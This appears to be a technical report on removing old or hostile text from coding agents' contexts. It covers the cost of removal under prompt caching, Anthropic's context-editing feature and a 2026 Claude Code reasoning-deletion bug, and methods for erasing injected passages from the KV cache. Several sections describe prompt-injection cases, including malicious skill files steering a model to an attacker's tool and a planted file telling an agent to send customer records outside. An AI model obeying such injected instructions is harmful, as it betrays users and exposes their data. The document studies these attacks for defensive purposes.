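In mini-SWE-agent, lost cache hits account for 90 of the 116 points that rolling masking added. Batching prevents nearly all of those lost hits. If the agents' actions had stayed the same, both batched and break-even masking would have saved money, up to 21 percent in SWE-agent. But the agents took so many extra steps that both methods lost money instead.

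The split breaks down the cost but doesn't prove what caused it, since an agent with a masked history would not have taken the recorded actions. But the extra steps look like attempts to recover lost material. In mini-SWE-agent, masking added 1.5 to 3 file reads and one or two searches per run, but no edits. In SWE-agent, agents under rolling masking reran 5.7 more commands whose output the harness had masked. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also found that agents reread more files when tool outputs were deleted. The share of file reads that repeated earlier ones rose to as much as 7.5 times its normal level when the harness deleted outputs after two steps, and as much as 10.6 times when it deleted them immediately.

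Yang and colleagues added the expected cost of extra steps to the break-even rule. On 78 other tasks in SWE-agent, the revised rule masked a third as often and reduced the extra cost from 14 to 4.3 percent. It didn't help in mini-SWE-agent.

### Why it is hard to choose what to remove

An agent wouldn't need to fetch anything again if the harness removed only useless text. Some useless text is easy to identify, such as a copy of a file the agent has since edited or the result of a command it has since rerun. Such provably stale outputs made up only 12 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's tool-output tokens. In a replay with fixed actions, masking them alone would have raised the cost by 1.4 percent at c = 0.1 and lowered it by 4.6 percent at c = 1.

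Agents probably ignore much more than that. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, checked which lines of tool output contained a value, such as a file path or a number, that the agent later mentioned in its messages, commands or reasoning. Those lines held 27 percent of the tokens. Some of the other 73 percent may have influenced the agent without being mentioned, but much of it was probably useless. But a harness has to decide what to remove during the run, before it is clear which lines the agent will use.

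Digests are a compromise that keeps the lines most likely to matter. On 78 tasks with Qwen3.6-27B at c = 0.1, they cost 17.7 percent less than batched placeholders but 2.4 percent more than an untouched history. No agent ever used the special command for retrieving the full text of a shortened output.

Shortening an output before the model first reads it avoids the cache problem. Yang and colleagues tried cutting every output over 2,000 characters to its first 1,400 and last 400, but runs grew from 52 to 60 commands and the cost rose by 3.6 percent at c = 0.1. In another test, the harness replaced repeated blocks in new outputs with references to the earlier copies still in the history. A replay had predicted a saving of about 4.5 percent, but in real runs the cost rose by 4 percent and the agents took more steps.

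### What would pay at current prices

A policy that saves money at c = 0.1 can lose money at c = 0.025, so Yang and colleagues tested whether any policy was cheaper than doing nothing for every c from 0.025 to 0.1 and every p from 4 to 6. Because cost is linear in both, they only needed to check the four corners of that range. None of the 33 combinations of policy, model and harness they checked was cheaper at all four corners.

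A few did better at a single price. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 171 steps per run, so each removal had many later requests in which to recoup its cost. Break-even masking reduced the model's cost by 12.7 percent at c = 0.1, though not statistically significantly. Masking also raised the share of tasks solved by 7.8 points, because fewer runs reached the model's context limit. At c = 0.025, the policy cost more than removing nothing.

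Digests worked better for the same model. In a confirmation test on 78 new tasks, they saved 16.6 percent at a cache price of c = 0.1, a significant result, but cost 7.2 percent more at c = 0.025. They broke even at about c = 0.036. With digests, a model that behaved the same way would save money at the cache price of Claude Opus 5.5 (c = 0.05) and lose money at that of Claude Fable 5.2 (c = 0.025).

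Summarization was 19 percent cheaper for Qwen3.8-27B at c = 0.1, but the saving was again not statistically significant, and the share of tasks solved was 7.8 percentage points lower.

Yang and colleagues also recalculated the break-even rule for c = 0.025 and ran it on the 201 tasks. The harness masked about 7 outputs per run instead of 36. This cost 16 to 19 percent less than the rule set for c = 0.1, but about the same as never removing anything. As the discount deepens, the cheapest policy gets closer to removing nothing.

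### Evidence from real bills

Yang and colleagues estimated costs by applying list-price ratios to recorded token counts. They had no invoices, and their main calculation left out cache expiry and the surcharge for writing to the cache. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) used the amounts Anthropic billed. It analyzed 2,848 Claude Code runs on 103 tasks with three Claude models, comparing the ordinary harness with three add-ons meant to reduce tokens.

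One of the add-ons, RTK-ML, condenses the output of shell commands, mainly searches, before it enters the history. It cut the tool output reaching the model by an estimated 38.4 percent, but the bill rose by 6.8 percent (95 percent interval 2.8 to 11.3). Since RTK-ML changes text only before the model reads it, a broken cache can't easily explain the increase. Spending on searching fell, but spending on later work, including more diagnosis, testing and repeated searches, rose by about four times as much. This fits the extra steps that Yang and colleagues found when they truncated outputs on arrival.

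An early version of RTK-ML also caused wrong answers because, when agents sent search results to another program to count, that program received the condensed results. Weinberger and Hozez fixed this before the main experiment, in which they detected no difference in success rates.

These sessions were short, averaging between four and five model turns, so there was little tool output to cut. At least three-quarters of the tokens read from the cache were Claude Code's own instructions and tool definitions. In a separate set of long sessions, an earlier system related to RTK-ML raised costs by 6.5 percent. Weinberger and Hozez disclose that RTK-ML was an experimental build by their own company, PointFive, so they are less likely to have tried to make it look bad.

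Headroom, a program that sits between the harness and the provider, raised the bill by 48 percent in Claude Code. In a smaller test with Codex, the estimated cost fell by 12 percent, but the runs took more than three times as long. Headroom reported compressing nothing in either case, and Weinberger and Hozez couldn't determine the cause of these results from outside the program. An add-on's effect in one harness therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in another.

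### When removal does save money

*TokenPilot* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes text from the history and still lowers the bill. The researchers tested it with GPT-5.4-mini at list prices (c = 0.1), on long sessions of many separate tasks, such as analyzing meeting transcripts or data files. Their figures come from the provider's own counts of cached and uncached tokens.

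TokenPilot first keeps the beginning of each request identical by moving timestamps, folder names and variable tool definitions out of the opening text. It also trims tool outputs as they arrive. Neither step edits old history, but together they reduced the total cost on PinchBench, a set of 123 office and programming tasks, from $7.24 to $4.22, mostly because far fewer tokens missed the cache.

The second part does remove old text. Every three turns, a small model checks which tasks are finished and whether later work might still need their material. The harness then deletes, in one batch, the text of finished tasks that no longer seems useful. This lowered the cost further, to $2.79, and the average score stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking after every turn caused more cache misses, and checking less often than every three turns let the history grow. When Xu and colleagues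 deleted each task's text as soon as the task was finished, the agent had to reread files from the beginning for later tasks that used them.

Deletion saved money here because the harness deleted completed tasks, which are large blocks that the agent is unlikely to need again, and because a long session leaves many requests over which to recover the cost. In a single software repair, by contrast, a file from 20 steps ago may still matter. A deeper discount would reduce the saving. Repricing the same token counts at c = 0.025 gives $2.71 without deletion and $2.31 with it, a saving of 15 percent instead of 34 percent.

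Trimming on arrival also worked better in TokenPilot than in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, perhaps because TokenPilot's agents used a tool to recover the full output. In a test that ran each task in its own session, removing that tool raised the cost from $2.87 to $4.03 and lowered the score from 80.9 to 77.1.

Real coding sessions may offer more such opportunities than benchmarks do. Park and colleagues found that benchmark runs averaged between 19,000 and 62,000 tokens, compared with about 99,000 in the TraceLab sessions and 140,000 in another collection of real use. In the longest sessions, cache reads made up as much as 73 percent of the cost, so shortening the history can save more. Park and colleagues report savings of up to 35 percent from a set of techniques that includes removing stale context at chosen moments. The set also includes combining several tool calls into one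 step, which saves cache reads without editing anything, so the 35 percent figure doesn't show how much removal saved.

### From old outputs to false or hostile text

All of these systems remove text to save money, and they choose it by age, length or likely usefulness. None of the experiments tested removing a false statement or an injected instruction. The Huawei experiments also used smaller models than commercial agents do, with reasoning turned off where possible, so gaps in the history might affect stronger models differently.

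The large cost increases came mostly from editing the history repeatedly, which isn't necessary for deleting one planted instruction. The success rates are also encouraging, because agents could usually finish their work even after losing a lot of old text.

It is a greater concern that agents tend to fetch lost material again. Suppose a harness blanks a web page's text in the context because it contains an attacker's instruction. If the agent still needs something from that page, it may reopen it and bring the instruction back as new text near the end of the history. A harness that removes hostile text would therefore also need to block the source or supply a clean copy of the useful part.

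## Anthropic's tool for clearing old content, and how it failed in Claude Code in 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic introduced context editing, a feature that removes old text from an agent's context so developers don't have to write code to do it. It selects text by age and amount, and one setting cancels deletions too small to justify breaking the cache. In spring 2026, Anthropic used the feature in Claude Code to delete old reasoning after the cache had expired. The deletion should have happened once, but a bug repeated it on every turn. The agent became forgetful, and customers probably used up their allowances faster.

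### What the server clears

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes two kinds of clearing, which developers can turn on separately. One removes old tool results, and the other removes thinking blocks, which are records of the model's reasoning that the developer sends back with later requests.

These are the settings for tool results.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `trigger` | 100,000 input tokens | Clearing starts once the context is larger than this |
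| `keep` | 3 tool calls | The most recent calls keep their results |
| `clear_at_least` | None | The server cancels a clearing that would remove fewer tokens than this |
| `exclude_tools` | None | Results from the listed tools always stay |
| `clear_tool_inputs` | Off | If on, the server also removes the details of each cleared call |

Above the trigger, the server replaces tool results, oldest first, with placeholders that show the model something was removed. The tool call normally stays, so the model can still see that it opened a particular file.

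For thinking blocks, the main setting controls how many recent turns keep their reasoning. A turn starts with a user message and includes all the tool calls that follow it. The default is one, counting the turn in progress, so when the user sends a new message, the server removes the reasoning from every earlier turn. If the developer doesn't turn this feature on, the model determines whether earlier reasoning is kept. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context editing* says that Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6 and all Fable and Mythos models keep all of it. Keeping all earlier reasoning also preserves the cache.

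The server makes these edits after the request arrives, so the developer's copy of the history stays complete. That helps anyone who later investigates an attack, because the copy still contains the hostile text. But it doesn't show what the model received. The server's response includes how many results and tokens were cleared, but not which ones.

*Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic tutorial, shows how easily someone can misjudge which content was cleared. Its agent read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, with the server set to keep the latest four results. A script in the tutorial then inferred from the settings that seven documents had been cleared. According to the server's counts, only four had, and the final context of 173,000 tokens was large enough to hold the other four. Anyone relying on the script would have wrongly concluded that the model could no longer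 read three of the remaining four.

### The minimum size of a deletion

Clearing text breaks the cache, so Anthropic advises developers to clear enough at once to justify the cost. The `clear_at_least` setting specifies that minimum. The sample configuration in Anthropic's guide sets the trigger at 30,000 tokens and the minimum at 5,000.

A fixed minimum only roughly approximates the break-even rule, because the rule depends on the amount removed (B), the text after it (S) and the number of requests still to come (R), while the setting controls only B. Suppose a 30,000-token context begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions. If the server clears the next 5,000, it has to write the 15,000 tokens that follow back to the cache. Including the surcharge for cache writes, the clearing breaks even after about 35 requests at c = 0.1 and 147 at c = 0.025. To break even within 50 requests at c = 0.025,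 the server would have to clear about as much text as follows the cleared part.

The minimum prevents the most wasteful edits, the small, repeated ones that made rolling masking so expensive in the Huawei experiments. But developers would probably need to set it much higher than the sample value to save money at current prices.

### How a hostile result can survive

None of the settings depends on whether a result is true or safe. He points out that clearing has no prompt to adjust, only numbers and lists of tools, so a developer can't tell the server to remove a particular false statement.

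Suppose an agent uses Anthropic's sample values, which trigger clearing at 30,000 tokens, keep the latest three tool results, and clear at least 5,000 tokens. Its context has 10,000 tokens of instructions and five tool results totaling 22,000 tokens. One result is an 800-token web page containing an attacker's instruction. The table shows what happens if the agent reads the five results in two different orders.

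| When the agent read the hostile page | Two oldest results | Three latest results | What the server clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Configuration file (9,000), test log (6,000) | Documentation (5,000), hostile page (800), search results (1,200) | The configuration file and the test log |
| First | Hostile page (800), search results (1,200) | Documentation (5,000), test log (6,000), configuration file (9,000) | Nothing, because 2,000 tokens is below the minimum |

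In the first case, the server removes two accurate files and keeps the attacker's page, which is protected until two more tool results arrive. In the second, the page is old enough to clear, but the server cancels the deletion because there isn't enough other old text to clear with it. Canceling is the right decision on cost, since removing 2,000 tokens with 20,000 after them would take 490 requests to break even at c = 0.025. The page can be cleared after the next tool call, when the documentation is no longer among the latest three results. By then, the model has read the attacker's instruction at least once more.

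The wait can be much longer with the default trigger of 100,000 tokens. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step takes 90 steps to reach it, and the server clears nothing before then.

Exclusions can keep hostile text in context for the whole session. Anthropic's sample configuration exempts web search from clearing, which makes sense for a research agent that needs to keep its sources, but web content is also one of the main routes for prompt injection.

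A hostile result can still have effects after the server clears it. Anthropic lets developers combine clearing with a memory tool, which the model uses to save notes in files outside the context. As the context approaches the trigger for clearing, the model receives an automatic warning to save anything important. If the model has treated a false statement in the result as true, it could copy it into a file that later sessions also read.

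A developer who knows which result is hostile can delete it from their own copy of the history before sending the next request. In the second case above, this would cost about 21 cents extra on Claude Fable 5.2. On the newest models, the deletion can also invalidate the thinking blocks after the deleted result, which clearing on the server never does.

### The 2025 results and the current advice

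Anthropic launched context editing alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, clearing alone improved performance by 29 percent in an internal evaluation of agents that search for information, and clearing combined with the memory tool improved it by 39 percent. Anthropic also reported that in a separate 100-turn web-search evaluation, clearing reduced token use by 84 percent and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exceeded the context limit.

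The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the baseline score, and it reports tokens rather than costs. Most of those tokens may have been cheap cache reads, so the cost could have fallen by much less than 84 percent. Much of the benefit may also have come from staying under the context limit. He notes that earlier models were limited to 200,000 tokens, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 accept a million. A task that once required clearing can now often run without it, although a very long context may still make the model less accurate.

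Anthropic now recommends compaction for most long conversations and context editing for cases that need finer control. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes compaction as summarizing old text and context editing as clearing it "by rule". Developers can supply instructions for the summary, so a developer who discovers a false statement could request a compaction at once and tell the model to leave the statement out.

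Without such an instruction, a false statement that matters to the task would probably survive compaction. In He's test, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced all eight documents. It contained all three central facts that He looked for and none of the three obscure details from the appendices. He used a simple text search on only one summary, but the result fits the purpose of compaction, which is to keep what the agent seems to need. The model writing the summary also has to read any hostile text in the history.

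### A one-time deletion that happened every turn

Claude Code depends heavily on caching. In February 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted its developers as saying that they monitor the cache hit rate and declare an incident if it falls too low. On subscription plans, the cache expires after an hour without use, according to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*.

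Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described an extreme case on Hacker News, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of history sends one message after more than an hour away. The server then writes all 900,000 tokens to the cache at once, which uses up a significant share of the user's allowance. At late-2026 list prices for Claude Fable 5.2, writing that many tokens to the one-hour cache would cost $14.40, compared with $0.18 to read them from a warm cache.

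Cherny's team first advised users on social media and added a tip to the product suggesting that they clear old conversations. It then tried dropping old tool results, old messages or old reasoning after an idle period. Dropping reasoning worked best, although Cherny didn't explain how the team measured this.

Claude Code began using context editing to clear old reasoning on March 26, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, explains the plan. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code would clear all but the latest reasoning. The cache would already have expired, so the deletion wouldn't invalidate it and would reduce the number of tokens to process at full price. After that one request, Claude Code would resume sending the full reasoning history.

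Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the deleted reasoning was supposed to return on the next request. If it was, the restored text would not have matched the newly cached version, and the server would have had to process much of the history again. The plan saves the most if the reasoning is deleted only once and never restored.

After a session had been idle for an hour, the bug caused every later request, not just the first, to include an instruction to keep only the latest reasoning. This continued until the user restarted the program. If the user sent a message while the agent was still working, the server treated it as the start of a new turn and also removed the reasoning from the current work.

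The agent's actions and their results stayed in the history, but the reasons for them disappeared. Anthropic writes that Claude continued "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing." Users reported that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic's guide mentions a placeholder for cleared tool results but none for cleared reasoning, so the model may have had no sign that anything was missing.

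The repeated deletions also kept breaking the cache, because each one removed a thinking block that earlier requests had cached. This made many later requests more expensive, although the change was meant to make one request cheaper. Anthropic believes the cache misses are why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

### Why the bug took so long to find

Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, 15 days after introducing it, and reset all subscribers' usage limits on April 23. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

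Two other changes made the complaints harder to interpret. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a change it reversed on April 7. On April 16, it added an instruction to write shorter messages, then removed the instruction four days later. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline in quality.

The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so new test sessions would not have shown it. Anthropic's staff had further trouble reproducing it because they were running an unrelated server experiment that customers didn't have, and because a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. Anthropic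 later had two of its models review the code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

Some customers often used idle sessions, which Anthropic had called a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 open after closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

Like most of the caching defects that Zhang and colleagues collected, this one produced no error message. The agent kept working, but less well. The server made the deletions, so the history stored on the user's computer probably still contained the missing reasoning and would not have revealed the problem. The counts in the server's responses might have revealed it, since they would have shown reasoning disappearing turn after turn. In its account, Anthropic doesn't mention whether anyone logged those counts or whether the alerts on the cache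 hit rate went off.

Some users also doubted Anthropic's explanation for the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes one who suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut its own costs and was using response time as an excuse. Anthropic gives response time as the reason in one part of its account and the user's cost in another. All three motives could be real, because processing fewer tokens is faster and saves money for both the customer and the provider.

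### How much harm the deletion did

Anthropic doesn't give a measurement of how much the lost reasoning hurt the agent's performance. The 3 percent drop it reports is for the instruction to write shorter messages. InfoQ cites an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing right away. But the lower default effort could have had the same effect, so the audit can't show how much the bug contributed.

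In controlled experiments, deleting reasoning or tool output seldom hurt the coding agents that Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested. But those agents worked on self-contained benchmark tasks, where the problem description and the code hold most of the necessary information. In a long session with a user, the agent may have rejected an approach hours earlier for a reason recorded only in its thinking. If that record is deleted, the agent could easily try the same approach again.

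The incident is still good evidence that routine removal can cause harm even when the text was a reasonable choice to delete. The deleted reasoning was old but not wrong, and deleting it once might have done little damage. Software that removes hostile text carries the same risk, because a rule meant to delete one dangerous passage could stay active by mistake or match harmless text later in the session. An overseer could limit this risk by running each safety removal once, logging it, and checking the next response for further deletions.

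### Waiting for a cold cache

Apart from the bug, the timing of Claude Code's deletion made sense, because with a cold cache there was no discount left to lose.

Anthropic gives similar advice about other changes that break the cache. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) suggests switching models or changing the effort setting right after a compaction, when much of the cache has to be rewritten anyway. Anthropic recommends compacting before a long break, because a model has to read the old history to summarize it, and reading costs less while the history is still cached. Deleting text by rule doesn't require a model to read it, so that can wait until after the break.

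A harness can also delay removing harmless clutter. It could keep a list of outdated files and superseded plans and delete them from the context at the next long pause or compaction, at little or no extra cost.

Waiting for the cache to expire is riskier when the content is an attacker's instruction, because the model may act on it in the next request. That request may come only seconds later, when the cache is almost certainly still warm. If the agent works through the night without long pauses, the cache may never expire. For a history of typical length, waiting would save little more than a dollar on Claude Fable 5.2, which is a poor reason to leave the instruction in place while the agent can still send emails or change files.

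## Erasing a malicious file from computation already stored

A provider could delete only a hostile passage's own keys and values, without reprocessing the text after it, but the stored results for that later text would still reflect the passage. In one test, a model still chose an attacker's tool in 53 of 100 cases after this deletion. Researchers have developed repairs that need little computation and work much better, but 14 of the 100 attacks still succeeded against the best one tested.

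### What deletion leaves behind

A passage can influence the model's next output directly, when new tokens attend to its keys and values, and indirectly, when they attend to later text whose keys and values it affected. Deleting the passage's entries from the cache stops only the direct influence.

The indirect influence can be much stronger. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave several open models a rule that an order can be canceled only if its status is "pending", and a field containing the status. After the models processed the text, Li replaced the field's keys and values with those for a different status and left the rest of the cache alone. The models still decided according to the old status. By Li's estimate, the field's own entries accounted for less than 1 percent of the decision. The models had already computed a conclusion while processing the text and stored it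 in the entries for later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. When Li recomputed everything after the field, the models decided correctly.

When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning before answering, updating the field alone was enough, because the model then read the field again. Reasoning might help less after a deletion, because there is no corrected value to read.

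### The cost of exact and local erasure

As before, P, B and S are the lengths of the text before the passage, the passage itself and the suffix. Exact erasure is an ordinary removal, so the server has to process all of S again. Each reprocessed token attends to every token before it, so each attention head in each layer makes about

S·P + S²/2

comparisons. A local edit builds new entries only for the passage, which takes about

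B·P + B²/2.

With 10,000 tokens before a 200-token passage and 50,000 after it, exact erasure takes 1.75 billion comparisons and a local edit takes 2 million. If nobody notices the passage until 100,000 tokens follow it, exact erasure takes 6 billion comparisons, while the local edit still takes 2 million.

Normally, only whoever runs the model can make a local edit. *Leyline* (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, 2026) lists the caching features that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer developers, and none of these features edits the stored computation in place. For these companies' customers, removing text means exact erasure at the prices given earlier.

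### Replacing the file's keys and values

A separate group at Georgia Tech and Meta (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a system called KVEraser to make local edits to the cache. KVEraser replaces the passage's keys and values with new ones and leaves the cache for the text before and after the passage unchanged. The replacement is as long as the passage, so later tokens keep their positions.

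Simply blanking the passage would leave its influence on the suffix, so the replacement has to counteract that influence. When a new token attends to the cache, the ideal result would be roughly

replacement's contribution ≈ clean suffix's contribution − actual suffix's contribution.

The replacement and the actual suffix would then add up to what a clean suffix would have contributed. The researchers offer this only as an intuition, and their training doesn't enforce it. The training rewards the eraser when the model answers as it would have if the passage had never been there.

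The eraser is the original model plus a set of additional weights, about 0.6 percent as many as the model has. It reads the stored prefix and the passage, then produces the replacement. The original model answers from the edited cache with the additional weights switched off. The eraser doesn't need the next question as input, so one edit can serve all later requests.

The first of two training stages used 80,000 examples from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues inserted a 100-token extract into a long article and asked the model for the words next to a given phrase. If the phrase bordered the extract, the model had to answer with the words on the other side of the extract, as if the extract weren't there. If the phrase was elsewhere, the model had to find text that the edit should have left intact. An eraser that merely damaged the cache around the extract would do badly on these questions.

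The second stage used about 11,500 examples of three tasks, and the researchers then tested the eraser on new examples of each.

In the first task, two sentences in a long text give different numbers for the same key. The eraser removes the earlier sentence, and the model has to report the number in the later one.

In the second task, the model has to answer a question about a long document that contains a misleading, unrelated passage, such as one about a different actor in the same film.

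In the third, the context includes a malicious skill file. Skill files contain instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and the malicious ones direct the model to a specific wrong tool. Some contain a "routing policy" that supposedly overrides the list of tools further down, while others contain a false notice that another tool has replaced the correct one.

For the second and third tasks, the researchers kept only cases in which the model was right without the planted text and wrong with it. Every attack in the tool test would therefore have succeeded without intervention.

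### How the methods compare

Li and colleagues compared KVEraser with full recomputation of the suffix, which is exact, and with three kinds of method that need less computation. The first, delete-and-shift, drops the passage's entries and moves the later ones up to close the gap. Keys also encode a token's position, so the server corrects the moved keys with a simple rotation. The second leaves the cache unchanged and adds an instruction to ignore the passage. The third, partial repair, recomputes 15 percent of the suffix, either just after the passage or just before the question.

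The table shows how often each approximate method produced the right result. The planted-number results are for Llama-3.1-8B with 32,000 tokens of context, and the others are for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Correct number | Correct answer despite a misleading passage | Correct tool despite a malicious file | Attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-shift | 3% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| Instruction to ignore the passage | 51% | 24% | 62% | 38% |
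| Partial repair after the passage | 29% | 80% | 42% | 44% |
| Partial repair before the question | 27% | 60% | 55% | 36% |
| KVEraser | 100% | 89% | 86% | 14% |

Full recomputation also found every planted number and was more accurate than KVEraser on the other two tasks. This is expected, because the model had answered all those cases correctly without the planted text.

KVEraser's advantage over full recomputation is speed. As the context in the planted-number test grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time Qwen3-8B took to edit the cache and answer rose by 29.6 percent with KVEraser and 17.6-fold with full recomputation. On Llama-3.1-8B at 32,000 tokens, full recomputation averaged 6.6 seconds per question and KVEraser 0.3 seconds. Full recomputation took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as KVEraser on the misleading passages and 10.7 times as long on the malicious files. The skill file comes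 near the start of the prompt, before the tool descriptions and the conversation, so full recomputation has to run nearly the whole context through the model again.

Delete-and-shift failed for different reasons in different tests. In the planted-number test, its wrong answers often contained the correct number along with others that matched neither sentence. The deletion seems to have garbled the cache, so the low score is not good evidence that the erased number survived. The tool test gives much better evidence that a deleted file can still influence the model. The model picked the attacker's tool in 53 cases even though the file's own keys and values were gone, so the stored results for the later text must have preserved the instruction's effect.

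The instruction to ignore the passage did worst on misleading passages, perhaps because it quoted the whole passage, which put the misleading text into the context a second time, right before the question. The instruction to disregard a malicious file did not repeat the file's contents, but 38 of the 100 attacks still succeeded.

In all 14 of KVEraser's failures in the tool test, the agent chose the attacker's tool. The 100 cases came from only 40 conversations, and the true failure rate could easily be as low as 8 percent or as high as 22 percent. An 11 percent error rate on misleading passages may be acceptable in exchange for faster answers, but a 14 percent failure rate is high for a defense against someone who can keep trying. If an attacker planted ten such files and each had an independent 14 percent chance of surviving erasure, at least one would survive 78 percent of the time.

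The rate could also be higher in real use than in the test, because the eraser had trained on 4,000 examples with malicious skill files, probably of the same two kinds, and the researchers didn't try files written to withstand erasure. But the prompts asked for a tool name without any explanation, and a model that reasons first might notice that the attacker's choice makes no sense.

Longer passages seem to be less of a problem. An eraser trained on passages of up to 100 tokens gave the correct answer 80 percent of the time at that length and 78 percent at 1,000 tokens.

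### Recomputing the parts that matter to the next question

*Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at LinkedIn that requires no training. It starts with delete-and-shift, then recomputes typically 2 to 5 percent of the suffix. For a 50,000-token suffix, 2 percent is 1,000 tokens.

The method uses this budget on the text most relevant to the next question. It scores each token in the suffix by its similarity to the words of the question, using the model's existing table of numerical word representations. It then divides the suffix into units such as sentences and paragraphs and ranks each unit by the average score of its four highest-scoring tokens. The server recomputes the units, starting with the highest-ranked, until the budget runs out.

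Yu and colleagues tested the method on 96 planted-number cases with contexts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The table shows the share of correct answers for five models.

| Model | Delete-and-shift only | 2% of the suffix, by relevance | 2% of the suffix, at random | Whole suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 89.6% | 2.1% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.5% | 95.8% | 16.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 90.6% | 2.1% | 100% |
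| GLM-4.5-Air | 11.5% | 100% | 18.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68.8% | 97.9% | 78.1% | 97.9% |

With a 5 percent budget, all five models scored between 96.9 and 100 percent. The budget has to go to whole stretches of text. When the researchers used the same 2 percent on the highest-scoring individual tokens, Qwen3-8B answered only 7.3 percent of cases correctly.

The planted-number test suits this method well because the question contains the same key as the sentence with the answer, so matching words finds the right sentence. The columns for random and relevant units show how much that match matters, since recomputing an equal amount of text elsewhere barely helped most of the models.

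The differences were much smaller on 400 ordinary questions about long documents. Yu and colleagues inserted an irrelevant passage into each document at three positions, then deleted it. They hadn't selected passages that misled the model, so there was less damage to repair than in the KVEraser tests. Llama-3.3-70B answered 54.7 percent correctly with delete-and-shift alone, 56.9 percent with a 5 percent repair, and 57.0 percent when it processed the whole prompt again. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 41.7, 43.4 and 43.3 percent. The repair also saved little time. Including the answer, it took 0.54 seconds on the Llama model, compared with 0.64 seconds for recomputing the whole suffix. On the Qwen model, the times were 2.04 and 2.16 seconds.

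In a separate experiment, researchers moved the text containing the answer from before a 256-token deletion to after it. On questions the models could answer from a clean context, recomputing the suffix improved accuracy by 6 percentage points more when the answer came after the deletion than when it came before. This fits the idea that the damage lies in the later text, but there was no clear difference in the probability of the correct answer, the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

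### Stale text and hostile text

Choosing what to repair based on the next question makes sense for stale text. An outdated delivery address does harm when someone asks about the delivery, and that question also shows which parts of the suffix to repair, namely those where the address matters.

An injected instruction may be unrelated to the next request. Suppose a planted file tells a coding agent to send customer records to an outside address whenever it writes a report. Someone deletes the file, then asks the agent to fix a failing test. The repair recomputes the text about the test but leaves at least 95 percent of the suffix as the model computed it when the instruction was still in the context. The agent fixes the test correctly, which makes the deletion look successful, but the instruction could still affect a report the agent writes ten steps later.

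The harness could repeat the repair before every step. If each repair recomputes 2 percent of the suffix's tokens, 50 repairs would process as many tokens as recomputing the whole suffix once. The result would still be less reliable, because each recomputed token attends to earlier tokens that the repair skipped, and those can still carry some of the deleted text's influence.

Yu and colleagues warn that a repaired cache may still contain deleted information, and that developers shouldn't take correct answers as proof that it is gone. The warning also applies to KVEraser because, although its repair doesn't depend on the next question, it leaves the suffix's stored results unchanged and relies on the replacement to offset them. KVEraser's training and tests cover only some of the situations in which the leftover influence might matter.

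For hostile text, full recomputation is therefore usually worth the small amount of extra computation. Methods that compute less are more useful where deletions are frequent and a mistake does little damage, as when a harness drops superseded search results at every step.

### Deletion inside Claude Code's cache

Claude Code may already delete content from the cache in place. After its source code became public, Jonathan Barazany, an outside analyst, had Claude examine it. His article, *Claude Code's Compaction Engine* (barazany.dev, 2026), describes a feature called `cache_edits`. When the cache is warm, the harness leaves old tool results in the request but adds an instruction for the server to delete particular results from the cached version. Because the request's text doesn't change, it still matches the cache, and the customer doesn't pay to process the later text again.

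The feature fits the way the rest of the code handles caching. According to barazany.dev's *The 5-Hour Quota, Boris's Tweet, and What the Source Code Actually Reveals* (2026), Claude Code checks its cache reads on every request. If they fall by more than 5 percent and more than 2,000 tokens, it logs the likely cause.

*Micro-Compaction*, a chapter of an online guide to the same source code, adds that `cache_edits` depends on a build setting, so some versions may not include it. When the number of tool results passes a threshold, the feature deletes all but the most recent. The harness has to repeat each deletion instruction in the same place in every later request.

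Both analysts describe the software on the user's computer, so we can't tell from their accounts what the server does with the later text's keys and values. If the server keeps them, as the lack of a reprocessing charge suggests, the tool result's influence could persist much as it did with delete-and-shift. By contrast, the clearing feature that Anthropic documents for developers breaks the cache, so the server recomputes the later text.

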